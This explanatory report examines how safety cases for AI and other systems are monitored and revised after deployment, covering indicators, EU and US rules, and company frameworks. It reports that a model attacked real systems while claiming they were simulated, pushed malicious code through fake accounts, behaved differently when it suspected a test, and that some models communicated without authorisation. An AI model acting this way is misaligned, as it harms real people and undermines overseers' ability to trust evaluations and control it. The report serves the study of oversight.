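The agent incidents seem to show the opposite, since Mythos 5 attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated. The two results are compatible because they involve different beliefs. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but less reason to hold back if it thinks the people it is dealing with don't exist. A test can create either belief, or both, so awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer.

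The belief that nothing was real doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, as Anthropic's resampling experiments had already suggested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's incident in simulation. The model often argued, with invalid arguments, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

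Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. It counts for little if a dangerous model would have behaved equally well. Bad behaviour is less ambiguous, because the model misbehaved despite having good reason to behave well.

Developers could measure how much this matters for their own models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because readers need the direction of the effect to know whether to trust the audit more or less.

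Without such measurements, people with similar results can disagree about what explains them. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible reasons are improved training and greater awareness of being tested. The newer models may have both, so simply comparing them with Mythos 5 can't show which reason is right. Researchers would have to compare the models while holding their awareness as constant as possible. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this, because awareness doesn't always appear in what the model writes.

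### Combining the two kinds of study

The sepsis studies measured what happened to real patients but did not separate several possible causes. The experiment with the extra sentence isolated a cause better, but it used a task designed to encourage misbehavior. Researchers can sometimes get some of both advantages by running a controlled comparison during real use.

The 2026 sepsis study ran the old and new versions on the same patients. The new version raised alerts while the old one kept calculating scores that no one saw. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new version did better at every one. A change in the patients can't explain the improvement, since both versions scored the same ones. Fine-tuning might, because each hospital had adapted the new version to its own records, and the researchers say they can't tell how it would have done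 without that.

A developer can also build tests from behavior it has seen in use. OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw it behave in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

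The length of the tasks, the model's greater ability or its access to real systems may have caused the behaviour, and watching the model in use couldn't separate these causes. The new tests could, if OpenAI ran them with short tasks as well as long ones. But they cover only the kinds of behaviour that staff happened to notice, and Cruise's check on its updated software had the same weakness.

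## Methods for detecting failed conditions and revising the case

OpenAI wrote new tests for its long-running model because staff happened to notice it misbehaving. Safety engineers have developed methods that depend less on luck. However, the best-known procedure for revising a safety case still begins only after someone notices a problem.

Some engineers have been reluctant to revise their arguments. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional view that if an argument needs updating after the system goes into operation, it was always invalid. Anyone who believes this has a motive to leave a failed condition alone, since revising the case would mean admitting a mistake. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider updates almost inevitable, even if nobody changes the system or the rules. Engineers write most safety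 cases before the system first runs, so they have to predict how it and its operators will behave.

### Tracing what a failed condition affects

Kelly and McDermid's procedure has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the element of the diagram that it challenges and put a cross on it.
3. Follow the arrows to every other element that the challenge might affect.
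4. Decide how to respond.
5. Repair the argument, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

Recognising a challenge to the safety case can be the hardest part of revising it. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case relies, perhaps implicitly, on drivers paying attention to the buzzer. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. A maintenance check would find nothing wrong, because the buzzer still works.

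How much of a safety case a challenge affects depends on which part it challenges. If the dosing company's grading software had skipped 3,000 answers, an engineer would put a cross on the test results and follow the arrows up to the claims that rely on them. The log entry about children instead challenges an assumption. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, this calls into question the strategy the assumption belongs to, every claim and piece of evidence beneath that strategy, and everything above that relies on any of them.

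The challenge spreads downwards because the lower claims inherit the assumption. Suppose one of them is that a pharmacist checks every answer about a child within an hour. If the chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day, the pharmacist has 20 answers to check when 1% of the questions concern children, but 400 when 20% do. The claim doesn't mention this percentage, so an engineer who checked only the claims above the failed assumption would miss the problem.

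The rules identify possible damage, and an engineer has to decide which of it is real. For example, a claim that two graders agreed on 99% of the test answers is about the past, so a change in the questions can't affect it. Kelly and McDermid want engineers to write down the reason for each decision, because a wrong "no impact" can hide the rest of the damage. Engineers may have to make many such decisions, since *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the published methods, found that these methods flag more elements than a change affects.

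In Kelly and McDermid's example, engineers discover a flaw in the software that calculated how fast a nuclear reactor's control system responds. The system has to respond within 5 seconds, and the faulty analysis had given a worst case of 2.7 seconds. Separate timing tests still support the 5-second claim, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for now. Kelly and McDermid think it is probably best to correct the software and run the analysis again. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineers have to change one lower-level claim, but the 5-second claim still holds.

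Leaving a margin and using independent kinds of evidence can both make an argument more robust in advance. The dosing company had a margin, since its test supported the 0.1% limit until the share of children's questions passed about 3.3%. Independent evidence would have helped less. If the company had also asked doctors to review 500 answers but chosen the questions to match the same expected mix, the review would have stopped applying to the real service at the same time as the test.

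### Choosing what to watch

Engineers can trace a challenge only after someone has recognised it. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, therefore starts from the assumptions. Engineers first analyse how each hazard could arise and list the assumptions behind their claim that it won't. For each assumption that could plausibly fail, they choose a warning sign and specify how and when to check for it and what to do if it appears.

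One of Leveson's examples is TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. It can't protect an aircraft from another whose transponder, the device that reports position and altitude, is missing or broken, so its designers assume that such aircraft will stay out of the airspace. They also assume that pilots will switch TCAS on before take-off, which an airline can check in audits. Other assumptions concern management. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions. If approvals took too long, engineers might start bypassing it, so Leveson suggests watching for longer approval times.

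Collecting more data cannot replace this analysis. Just before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident.

Leveson also advises engineers to ask whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. People are bad at such estimates, and they can stop discussing a risk once they have a low number. Boeing 787 lithium-ion batteries were estimated to have one hazardous event in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The drawback of her approach is that almost any assumption about people could fail, so she gives priority to the assumptions behind the most severe hazards.

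For foreseeable changes, Leveson uses "signposts", points at which engineers have agreed in advance to review the safety case. The dosing company could have made any advertising contract with a parenting magazine a signpost. AISI had no signpost for its agents' internet access. Signposts don't help with unplanned changes, such as a link from another website, so the dosing company also has to keep checking the assumptions directly.

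### An indicator for the dosing chatbot

UL 4600, Koopman's autonomous-vehicle standard, uses safety performance indicators for such checks. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A metric that lacks a threshold or a linked claim is not a safety performance indicator.

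An indicator for the 1% assumption could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Each week, the company has good evidence that no more than 3.3% of questions concern children |
| Data source | 1,000 questions chosen at random from that week's log |
| Measurement | A trained reader counts the questions about children |
| Threshold | 20 questions |
| Response at 20 or more | The same day, the service starts referring parents to a pharmacist; within a week, pharmacists audit real answers about children |
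| Person responsible | A safety manager whose targets don't depend on how many people use the service |

The threshold is well below 3.3% to allow for chance variation between samples. If the true share were 3.3%, a sample would contain about 33 questions about children, and the count would fall below 20 less than once in a hundred weeks. If the share were still 1%, the count would reach 20 about once in 300 weeks, so the company could expect a false alarm roughly every six years. At the share the engineer found, the count would be about 200.

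Even with a weekly count, if the service answers 70,000 questions a week, parents could receive 14,000 answers before anyone sees the first bad count. A fast-growing service should therefore take a sample after a fixed number of questions rather than once a week.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which record harm or other events after they happen, from leading indicators, which can warn of them beforehand. Under the standard, a developer cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. The count of children's questions is a leading indicator, since it can change before anyone gets a harmful answer. Some indicators also need a minimum value below which they trigger an alarm. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, a count of zero classifier flags should have triggered one.

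Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but not necessarily true if the indicator stays within it. For example, if parents of newborns replaced parents of teenagers, the company's count would stay the same while the questions became more dangerous. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have its own indicator.

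Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-indicators, which monitor the indicators themselves. One triggers when someone is harmed without warning from any lower-level indicator. Another triggers when an indicator crosses its threshold again before staff have finished analysing the previous crossing, a sign that they can't keep up. A third triggers when a fix doesn't prevent further violations, as happened with Waymo's school-bus update. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tested these ideas in practice, and the most important meta-indicator, the one for harm without warning, is itself a lagging indicator.

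### Connecting the indicators to the argument

An indicator is of little use if its readings don't reach the people who maintain the safety case. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) introduced the dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* to help engineers act on risks throughout a system's life, and illustrated it with an example from aviation. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes its aim as checking at run time whether the assumptions made during design are still valid.

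In the dosing case, a weekly count of 200 would cause the software to mark the 1% assumption as false and then the top claim as unsupported. It would also list the lower claims that need checking and alert the safety manager, so nobody would have to remember that the safety argument depended on a number in a usage report.

Cârlan and co-authors proposed such a system for frontier AI in 2024. It combines safety performance indicators with "Checkable Safety Arguments", which are written so that software can check them (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, 2026). It is meant to keep replacing old evidence as a model's behaviour and uses change.

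Practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper about robots that work alongside people. Lee and colleagues think that using dynamic safety cases for frontier AI would require more automation, common standards for the tools and agreement on which live data to trust. They also warn that the volume of operating data could be overwhelming. Buhl and colleagues had listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question.

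Software also can't do all of this work. Kelly and McDermid built their procedure into a software tool, but it only prompts an engineer to consider each possible effect, and the engineer has to judge whether the effect is real. Comparing a count with a threshold is easy and would not have required special software at the dosing company, where the problem was that nobody had been counting.

Lee and colleagues offer safety case templates, including one for systems that developers keep changing. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version did no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators stayed within limits set in advance. The developer also records who approved the revised case.

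The comparison between versions needs care because the template requires only that the tests show no statistically significant decline. Suppose an update makes the dosing chatbot ten times worse, raising its rate of harmful answers from 0.03% to 0.3%. A test of 300 questions would still produce no harmful answers about 40% of the time, and the company could truthfully report no significant decline. A smaller test would be even easier to pass. Another of Lee and colleagues' templates is better because it requires the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is not worse by more than a fixed margin. However, they illustrate it with an AI system for assessing government tenders rather than a series of updates.

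### Deciding which doubt to investigate first

A developer that monitors its system closely will have more doubts than it can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the widest changes if confirmed. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the doubt proved unjustified, and effort is the work needed to find out. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a team can give them different weights. In one example, the safety case assumes that cyberattacks are detected within a day, and one doubt is that a new kind of attack could go unnoticed for weeks. This doubt has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, and it scores 1.38. A doubt about whether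 managers would really shut the model down scores 0.85, so the team would investigate it later.

Adding probability to impact can rank doubts oddly. With equal weights and equal effort, a doubt that is 90% likely to be justified but has no effect on the top claim would outrank one that is 30% likely to be justified and has an impact of 0.4. Multiplying probability by impact would reverse the order. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights matters a great deal, and that their method treats doubts as independent when they may not be.

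The score also leaves out how much harm could happen during the investigation. Before release, an investigation mainly causes delay, but once people are using the system, they may be at risk every day it continues. A developer could therefore restrict the use in question before ranking the doubts.

### Responding to a failed condition

When a developer has confirmed that a condition is false, it has five main options, which it can combine.

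| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | The developer can recognise the affected uses and stop only those | The dosing chatbot refers parents to a pharmacist |
| Restore the condition | The condition depends on something the developer controls | Testers cut an agent's environment off from the internet |
| Gather new evidence | The system may be safe in the new conditions, and people are protected in the meantime | Pharmacists audit real answers about children |
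| Replace the argument | No amount of evidence of the old kind would be enough | Anthropic argues from safeguards once it can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities |
| Withdraw the system | The developer can't separate safe uses from unsafe ones, and the possible harm is severe | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

The response can be proportionate to the risk. For automated vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering speeds, to keeping the vehicles out of certain areas, to taking the whole fleet off the road. The time available to respond depends on how much the risk has risen and how many vehicles are running.

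An interim measure must not depend on the condition that has just failed. The FAA's instructions to pilots after the Lion Air crash had this flaw. The dosing company would make the same mistake if it left the service running and added a note asking parents to mention their child's age, assuming that the chatbot handles such questions well.

Every repair also changes the system, so Kelly and McDermid want engineers to trace its effects as carefully as those of the original problem. Suppose the chatbot starts refusing questions about children. Some parents will learn to leave out the child's age and ask as if the medicine were for themselves. The share of questions that mention children may fall to 1%, returning the indicator to normal. But the chatbot will then give adult doses to parents of small children, which is worse than before. To catch this, the company would have to look for people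 who rephrase a question after a refusal.

### Looking for conditions nobody wrote down

None of these methods can detect the failure of a condition that nobody thought of. If a fifth of the dosing chatbot's questions were about dogs, the share of children's questions would stay at 1% and no alarm would go off.

A more systematic search finds more conditions. Leveson reports a trial at a drinking-water treatment plant in which analysts used an extension of her hazard analysis to look for warning signs. They identified 43, but the plant's staff were already using only six of them. Managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 were important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial shows that the staff's own list was far from complete, but it doesn't show how many signs the new method missed.

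Unstated assumptions about people are especially common. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process in which designers work through a variety of scenarios, using two kinds of diagram to examine whether the design lets people anticipate what the system will do next and stay in control. Designers record the context in which each assumption holds, and repeat the exercise on a schedule or whenever something in operation suggests the assumptions have changed.

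Barrett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that its safety case has failed and asks what the most likely reason would be. They also want people outside the team, and then outside the company, to look for flaws, because a developer arguing that its own system is safe tends to find reasons why it is. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved thought it helped that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

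A developer can also watch for unfamiliar uses without knowing in advance what they will be. The dosing company could sort real questions into the categories its test covered and set a threshold for the number that fit none of them. Questions about dogs would soon exceed that threshold. But this method would not have exposed Anthropic's unprotected feedback platforms, where the conversations may have looked ordinary. Anthropic might have found those by comparing the total number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked, since the difference should have matched the traffic from customers with exemptions.

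Neither check would find everything. Barrett and colleagues note a circularity in using monitoring to deal with unknown risks, since nobody can be sure that a monitor will recognise something new. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, so that a system can cope when monitoring misses something unforeseen.

### Changing the claim to fit events

Kelly and McDermid suggest first considering whether to weaken the claim so that the argument still holds. The dosing company could do this quickly by raising its limit on the rate of harm from 0.1% to 1%. With a fifth of the questions about children, its old test rules out only rates above about 0.62%, so it would support the weaker claim, but the chatbot would be no safer.

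Leveson describes how, before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, managers turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. They then raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to suit the warmer chemical, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

But raising a threshold is sometimes justified. If the buzzer in the train cab often sounds when there is no danger, making it less sensitive could get drivers to take it seriously again. The railway would need evidence that the alarms were false. At Bhopal, by contrast, the chemical really was warmer than the operating rules allowed.

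Several safeguards make it harder to pass off the second kind of change as the first. Leveson wants organisations to write their action plans before an assumption fails, because people who face a costly response tend to deny that it is needed. She adds that an independent body may have to do the monitoring instead of managers who are under pressure to deliver. With the preset limits and approval records that Lee and colleagues describe, an outsider could see when a company moved a threshold and who agreed to it. Because the company had to justify its original limit when it wrote the case, the record would also show whether it had a new reason for the change.

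These safeguards can weaken too. At NASA, an engineer could waive a technical requirement with approval from an authorized person, and Leveson lists waivers that had become routine among the causes of the Columbia accident. A company could guard against this by counting how often it loosens a limit and using that count as an indicator with its own threshold.

Small changes need watching as much as large ones. If the dosing company compares each update only with the previous version and accepts a rate of harm up to 10% higher each time, ten updates could all pass and still leave the chatbot with 2.6 times the original rate. The company therefore also has to test each version against the fixed limit of 0.1%.

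## When revision is required and what is done in practice

No rule obliges the dosing company to keep its safety case up to date, so it can choose whether to test every version against its 0.1% limit. But developers of the most capable AI models who have signed the European code of practice must revise their argument once something has undermined it, even if nobody has been harmed. American state laws mostly require developers to report what happened.

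### Europe's duty to revise

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that carry "systemic risks", such as helping someone carry out a biological attack. Developers can meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), but signing it is optional because they may demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

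A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report resembles a safety case, though the Code doesn't call it one. It includes a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, the test results, and the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The developer must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would "no longer hold". These are applicability conditions stated in the negative. If the Code covered the dosing chatbot, the company would have to write that its argument fails if more than about 3.3% of questions concern children.

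After release, signatories must also update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and each resembles a case from earlier sections.

| Ground for an update | A comparable case |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the report has come about | The share of children's questions passes its limit |
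| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will | Fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals |
| Its use, or the systems it is built into, have changed materially, or will | A veterinary website links to the dosing chatbot |
| Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one | MCAS activates wrongly on the flight before the Lion Air crash |
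| Developments undermine the external validity of the tests, improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is inaccurate | Researchers find that a model behaves better when it suspects a test |

The last ground covers undercutting defeaters almost explicitly, since external validity is the extent to which a test's results hold outside the test. Only the fourth ground mentions incidents, including near misses and incidents involving other companies' models. Under this wording, an incident at one company can oblige another to revise its argument. Anthropic's review of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 was voluntary.

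Under these rules, the colleague at the dosing company would win the argument with the manager about the safety case. Another measure in the Code covers the separate decision to suspend a service. It requires a developer that can no longer judge the risks acceptable to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

The deadline for a revision depends on its cause. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For any other cause, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem, and then five business days to send the AI Office the updated report. The update must include a log of what changed and why. Developers must also provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due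 for release within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

The duty's weak point is that the time limit starts only when the developer becomes aware of the problem. For eleven months, nobody at Anthropic realised that the classifiers were off on its feedback platforms, so a duty like this one would not yet have applied. The Code requires monitoring after release, which is meant to prevent such ignorance, and lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws. Some of these might have revealed the gap, but none checks that the safeguards run on all of a model's traffic. The developer's safety margin is also supposed to allow for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". That instruction is useful, but it is hard to set a margin for a safeguard that is off without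 anyone knowing.

"Reasonable" is also undefined. Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026 and published its corrected verdict in mid-August, and it is unclear from the wording whether four months would be acceptable.

### How OpenAI reads the duty

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI turns these duties into company rules. It uses the same "materially undermined" test and documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification may stop holding, but some of the details are narrower.

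The Code's example of a ground for an update is a material change in how people use a model. The corresponding example in OpenAI's framework is a change in use that materially increases risk. Evidence like the dosing engineer's log entry, which showed a change in use but no extra harm, satisfies the Code's example but does not clearly satisfy OpenAI's, which requires evidence closer to a rebuttal before the revision starts.

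The six-month rule has changed in a similar way. One of the Code's three grounds for skipping the regular update is that the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (what it is in a position to do, such as using a particular tool) have all stayed the same. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is needed, and considers none necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. It could therefore skip the regular update for a model that had gained access to customers' email but had the same capabilities, unless it judged that the new access had undermined its justification.

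The framework is a public summary of a longer document, and its examples aren't meant to be complete. But OpenAI also promises updates only for models covered by the EU's Act. The same framework is the company's official safety framework under Californian law, and it contains no such promise for a model sold only in the United States.

### Reports after an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act will have similar requirements, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Of the rules in the table, only those in the first and last rows require the safety argument itself.

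| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | The justification has been materially undermined | A revised argument | A reasonable time |
| EU Code, serious incidents | Serious harm, disruption or a cybersecurity breach involving the model | A report, later a root cause analysis | 2 to 15 days for the first report |
| California | A critical safety incident | A report | 15 days |
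| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | A report | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The calendar | A new Risk Report | Every three to six months |

The Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A serious incident is also a ground for updating the Model Report, so a developer in Europe may have to submit both an incident report and an updated Model Report.

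A rule that applies only to incidents will miss most failed conditions. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and other actual harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The classifier gap would probably not have qualified, because it involved no known harm and no deception by a model.

An accurate incident report can also leave the safety case unrevised, because the company has to describe the event but need not say which of its claims the event has undermined. Cruise filed one-day and ten-day reports on its San Francisco crash, and both omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A duty to revise the safety case doesn't make a company honest, but it would have required Cruise to explain why its cars could still pull over safely after hitting someone.

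It makes sense to give developers days to report and longer to revise, because their first explanation may be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic first attributed its agent incidents mainly to the test set-up, then withdrew that explanation six weeks later after running experiments. A revised argument due within five days would have contained the wrong explanation. A better rule might require the developer to mark the affected claims as unsupported straight away and allow more time to revise the argument.

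Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the timing, contents and outside review of the company's Risk Reports. Regular publication means that the company will restate its argument even if nobody has noticed a problem, and writing it out again may reveal one. It also means that a correction can wait for the next report, as the one about the feedback platforms did.

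Regular reports are easier to compare if the standard stays the same. Anthropic issued three versions of the policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August Risk Report has a section on these changes, which include updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the February and August verdicts on those two dangers therefore has to check whether the threshold changed as well as the risk. Outsiders can do this because the company lists the changes.

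One of the new versions strengthened outside review. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request a review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, as Anthropic explained in April. The research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent, but adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

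### Stopping a training run

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting a safety document that dated mostly from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were still theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's decision to pause some work by saying its own guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That may be true when the guardrails are running, but Anthropic had disclosed the gap on its feedback platforms only days earlier.

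On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

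The guidelines contain a stricter trigger for action than any of the laws. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. The problem need not have caused harm, and nobody has to prove first that it does invalidate the case. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for a Chinese financial news site, describes the other safeguards:

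- A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
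- Staff keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause with experiments and publishes its findings.

The automatic pause addresses a failure that preceded the Hugging Face incident. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models communicating without authorisation and didn't escalate it. Stopping a run at that time required staff to act, but under the new rule a priority alert would pause it unless they chose to keep it going. The rule would have helped in May only if the monitoring had classed the behaviour as a priority.

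OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, so there is no record yet of how they work. They also cover training, where the company loses time and computing power if it pauses. Pausing a product would disappoint customers as well, and the leaders who hold the vetoes would face more pressure not to use them.

### What engineers do

Older industries have had rules about updating safety cases for decades, but there is little research on how engineers follow them. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) asked engineers how they work out what a change does to their safety evidence. It received 97 valid responses from 28 countries, covering 16 fields of application and 47 safety standards. Respondents had most often done this analysis while developing a system, usually because a specification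 had changed. They had most often done it entirely by hand, and the difficulty they mentioned most was inadequate software tools.

These answers fit the criticism that safety cases get most of their attention before release. The survey can't show how often engineers overlook a failed condition in operation, because they can't report what they didn't notice. Its sample of 97 people across 16 fields is also too small to compare industries.

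*Safety Case Maintenance*, a 2021 review of published methods, also finds that safety standards in several industries call for engineers to keep a safety case up to date but don't explain how. Researchers have proposed partly automated methods, and Kelly and McDermid's procedure has been available for more than twenty years, but companies still mostly do the work manually, which is expensive and prone to error.

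Gohar and colleagues collected doubts about assurance cases, called defeaters, from twenty years of literature on the subject. They sorted them into seven broad categories so that a reviewer can go through the categories one at a time. The collection can contain only published doubts. Companies rarely publish a safety case, let alone the objections to it, so doubts that arose in service are likely to be underrepresented.

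### What an outside reader can change

METR's review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a rare public example of testing that led a developer to change its argument. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model.

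METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also covered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it replaced the researchers.

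By the four questions used earlier, the miscounted answer is a false premise and the neglect of partial automation is a gap in the reasoning. Neither is a failed condition, since a careful reader could have found both in the text. An outside reviewer is well placed to catch such faults. The unprotected feedback platforms existed at the same time but could not be found by reading the text.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Experience after release supported a conclusion that the original argument had failed to establish, the reverse of what happened to the dosing company. METR's tests are better evidence than the absence of reports, because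 a company that had automated a whole field of research might have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. The absence of reports still deserves some weight, since that would be hard to keep quiet for long.

The review led to two documents. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommends reading the first, which is sensible. If only the corrected argument were available, readers couldn't see that it had needed correcting, or judge how far to trust the next one before a reviewer has checked it.

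### Would approval be for show?

METR could criticise the February report but had no power to stop anything. Some people in the AI industry want to give auditors that power. Under their proposal, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns.

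*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues that such pacing would fail at present. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without agreed principles, while the companies pressed to continue. The likely result is "safetywashing", in which dangerous work carries on as before but with a stamp of approval.

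The Nimrod safety case shows that this can happen even with an aircraft that engineers had known for 30 years. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, also accept that a complete and correct one for frontier AI isn't yet possible. So the disagreement is more about what auditors will do when an argument is neither convincing nor refuted than about the state of the science. An unsupported claim stops the work if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if the auditor has to show that it is dangerous. The proposal puts the burden on the developer, but Westover expects commercial pressure to shift it to the auditor.

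METR's review shows how awkward the choice would be. METR found the argument inadequate but the model's risk very low. An auditor applying the rule strictly would have halted work over a model it considered safe. An auditor who approved the model would have accepted the conclusion for reasons the company had not given, which could become a habit. Westover lists both pausing too long and approving too easily as dangers, but thinks the second is greater.

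Auditors may still be able to use a safety case to justify stopping a deployment, even if they can never properly use it to approve one. At the dosing company, exposing a false condition took far less data than supporting the claim about harm. When a developer has to write down its conditions, auditors can check them, and a false condition is harder to explain away than a general worry. This works only for conditions that someone has listed and can observe.

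Westover also objects that even if auditors could tell perfectly which deployments are dangerous, thieves could steal a company's methods and build their own model, whatever the company decided about deploying its own. A safety case can cover theft of the model, as Anthropic's February argument did, but it has no obvious place for theft of methods. Judging one deployment at a time may also mean slowing down too late. Westover prefers limits that need no case-by-case judgement while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. One such limit would bar AI companies from using any model less than six months old in their own AI research.

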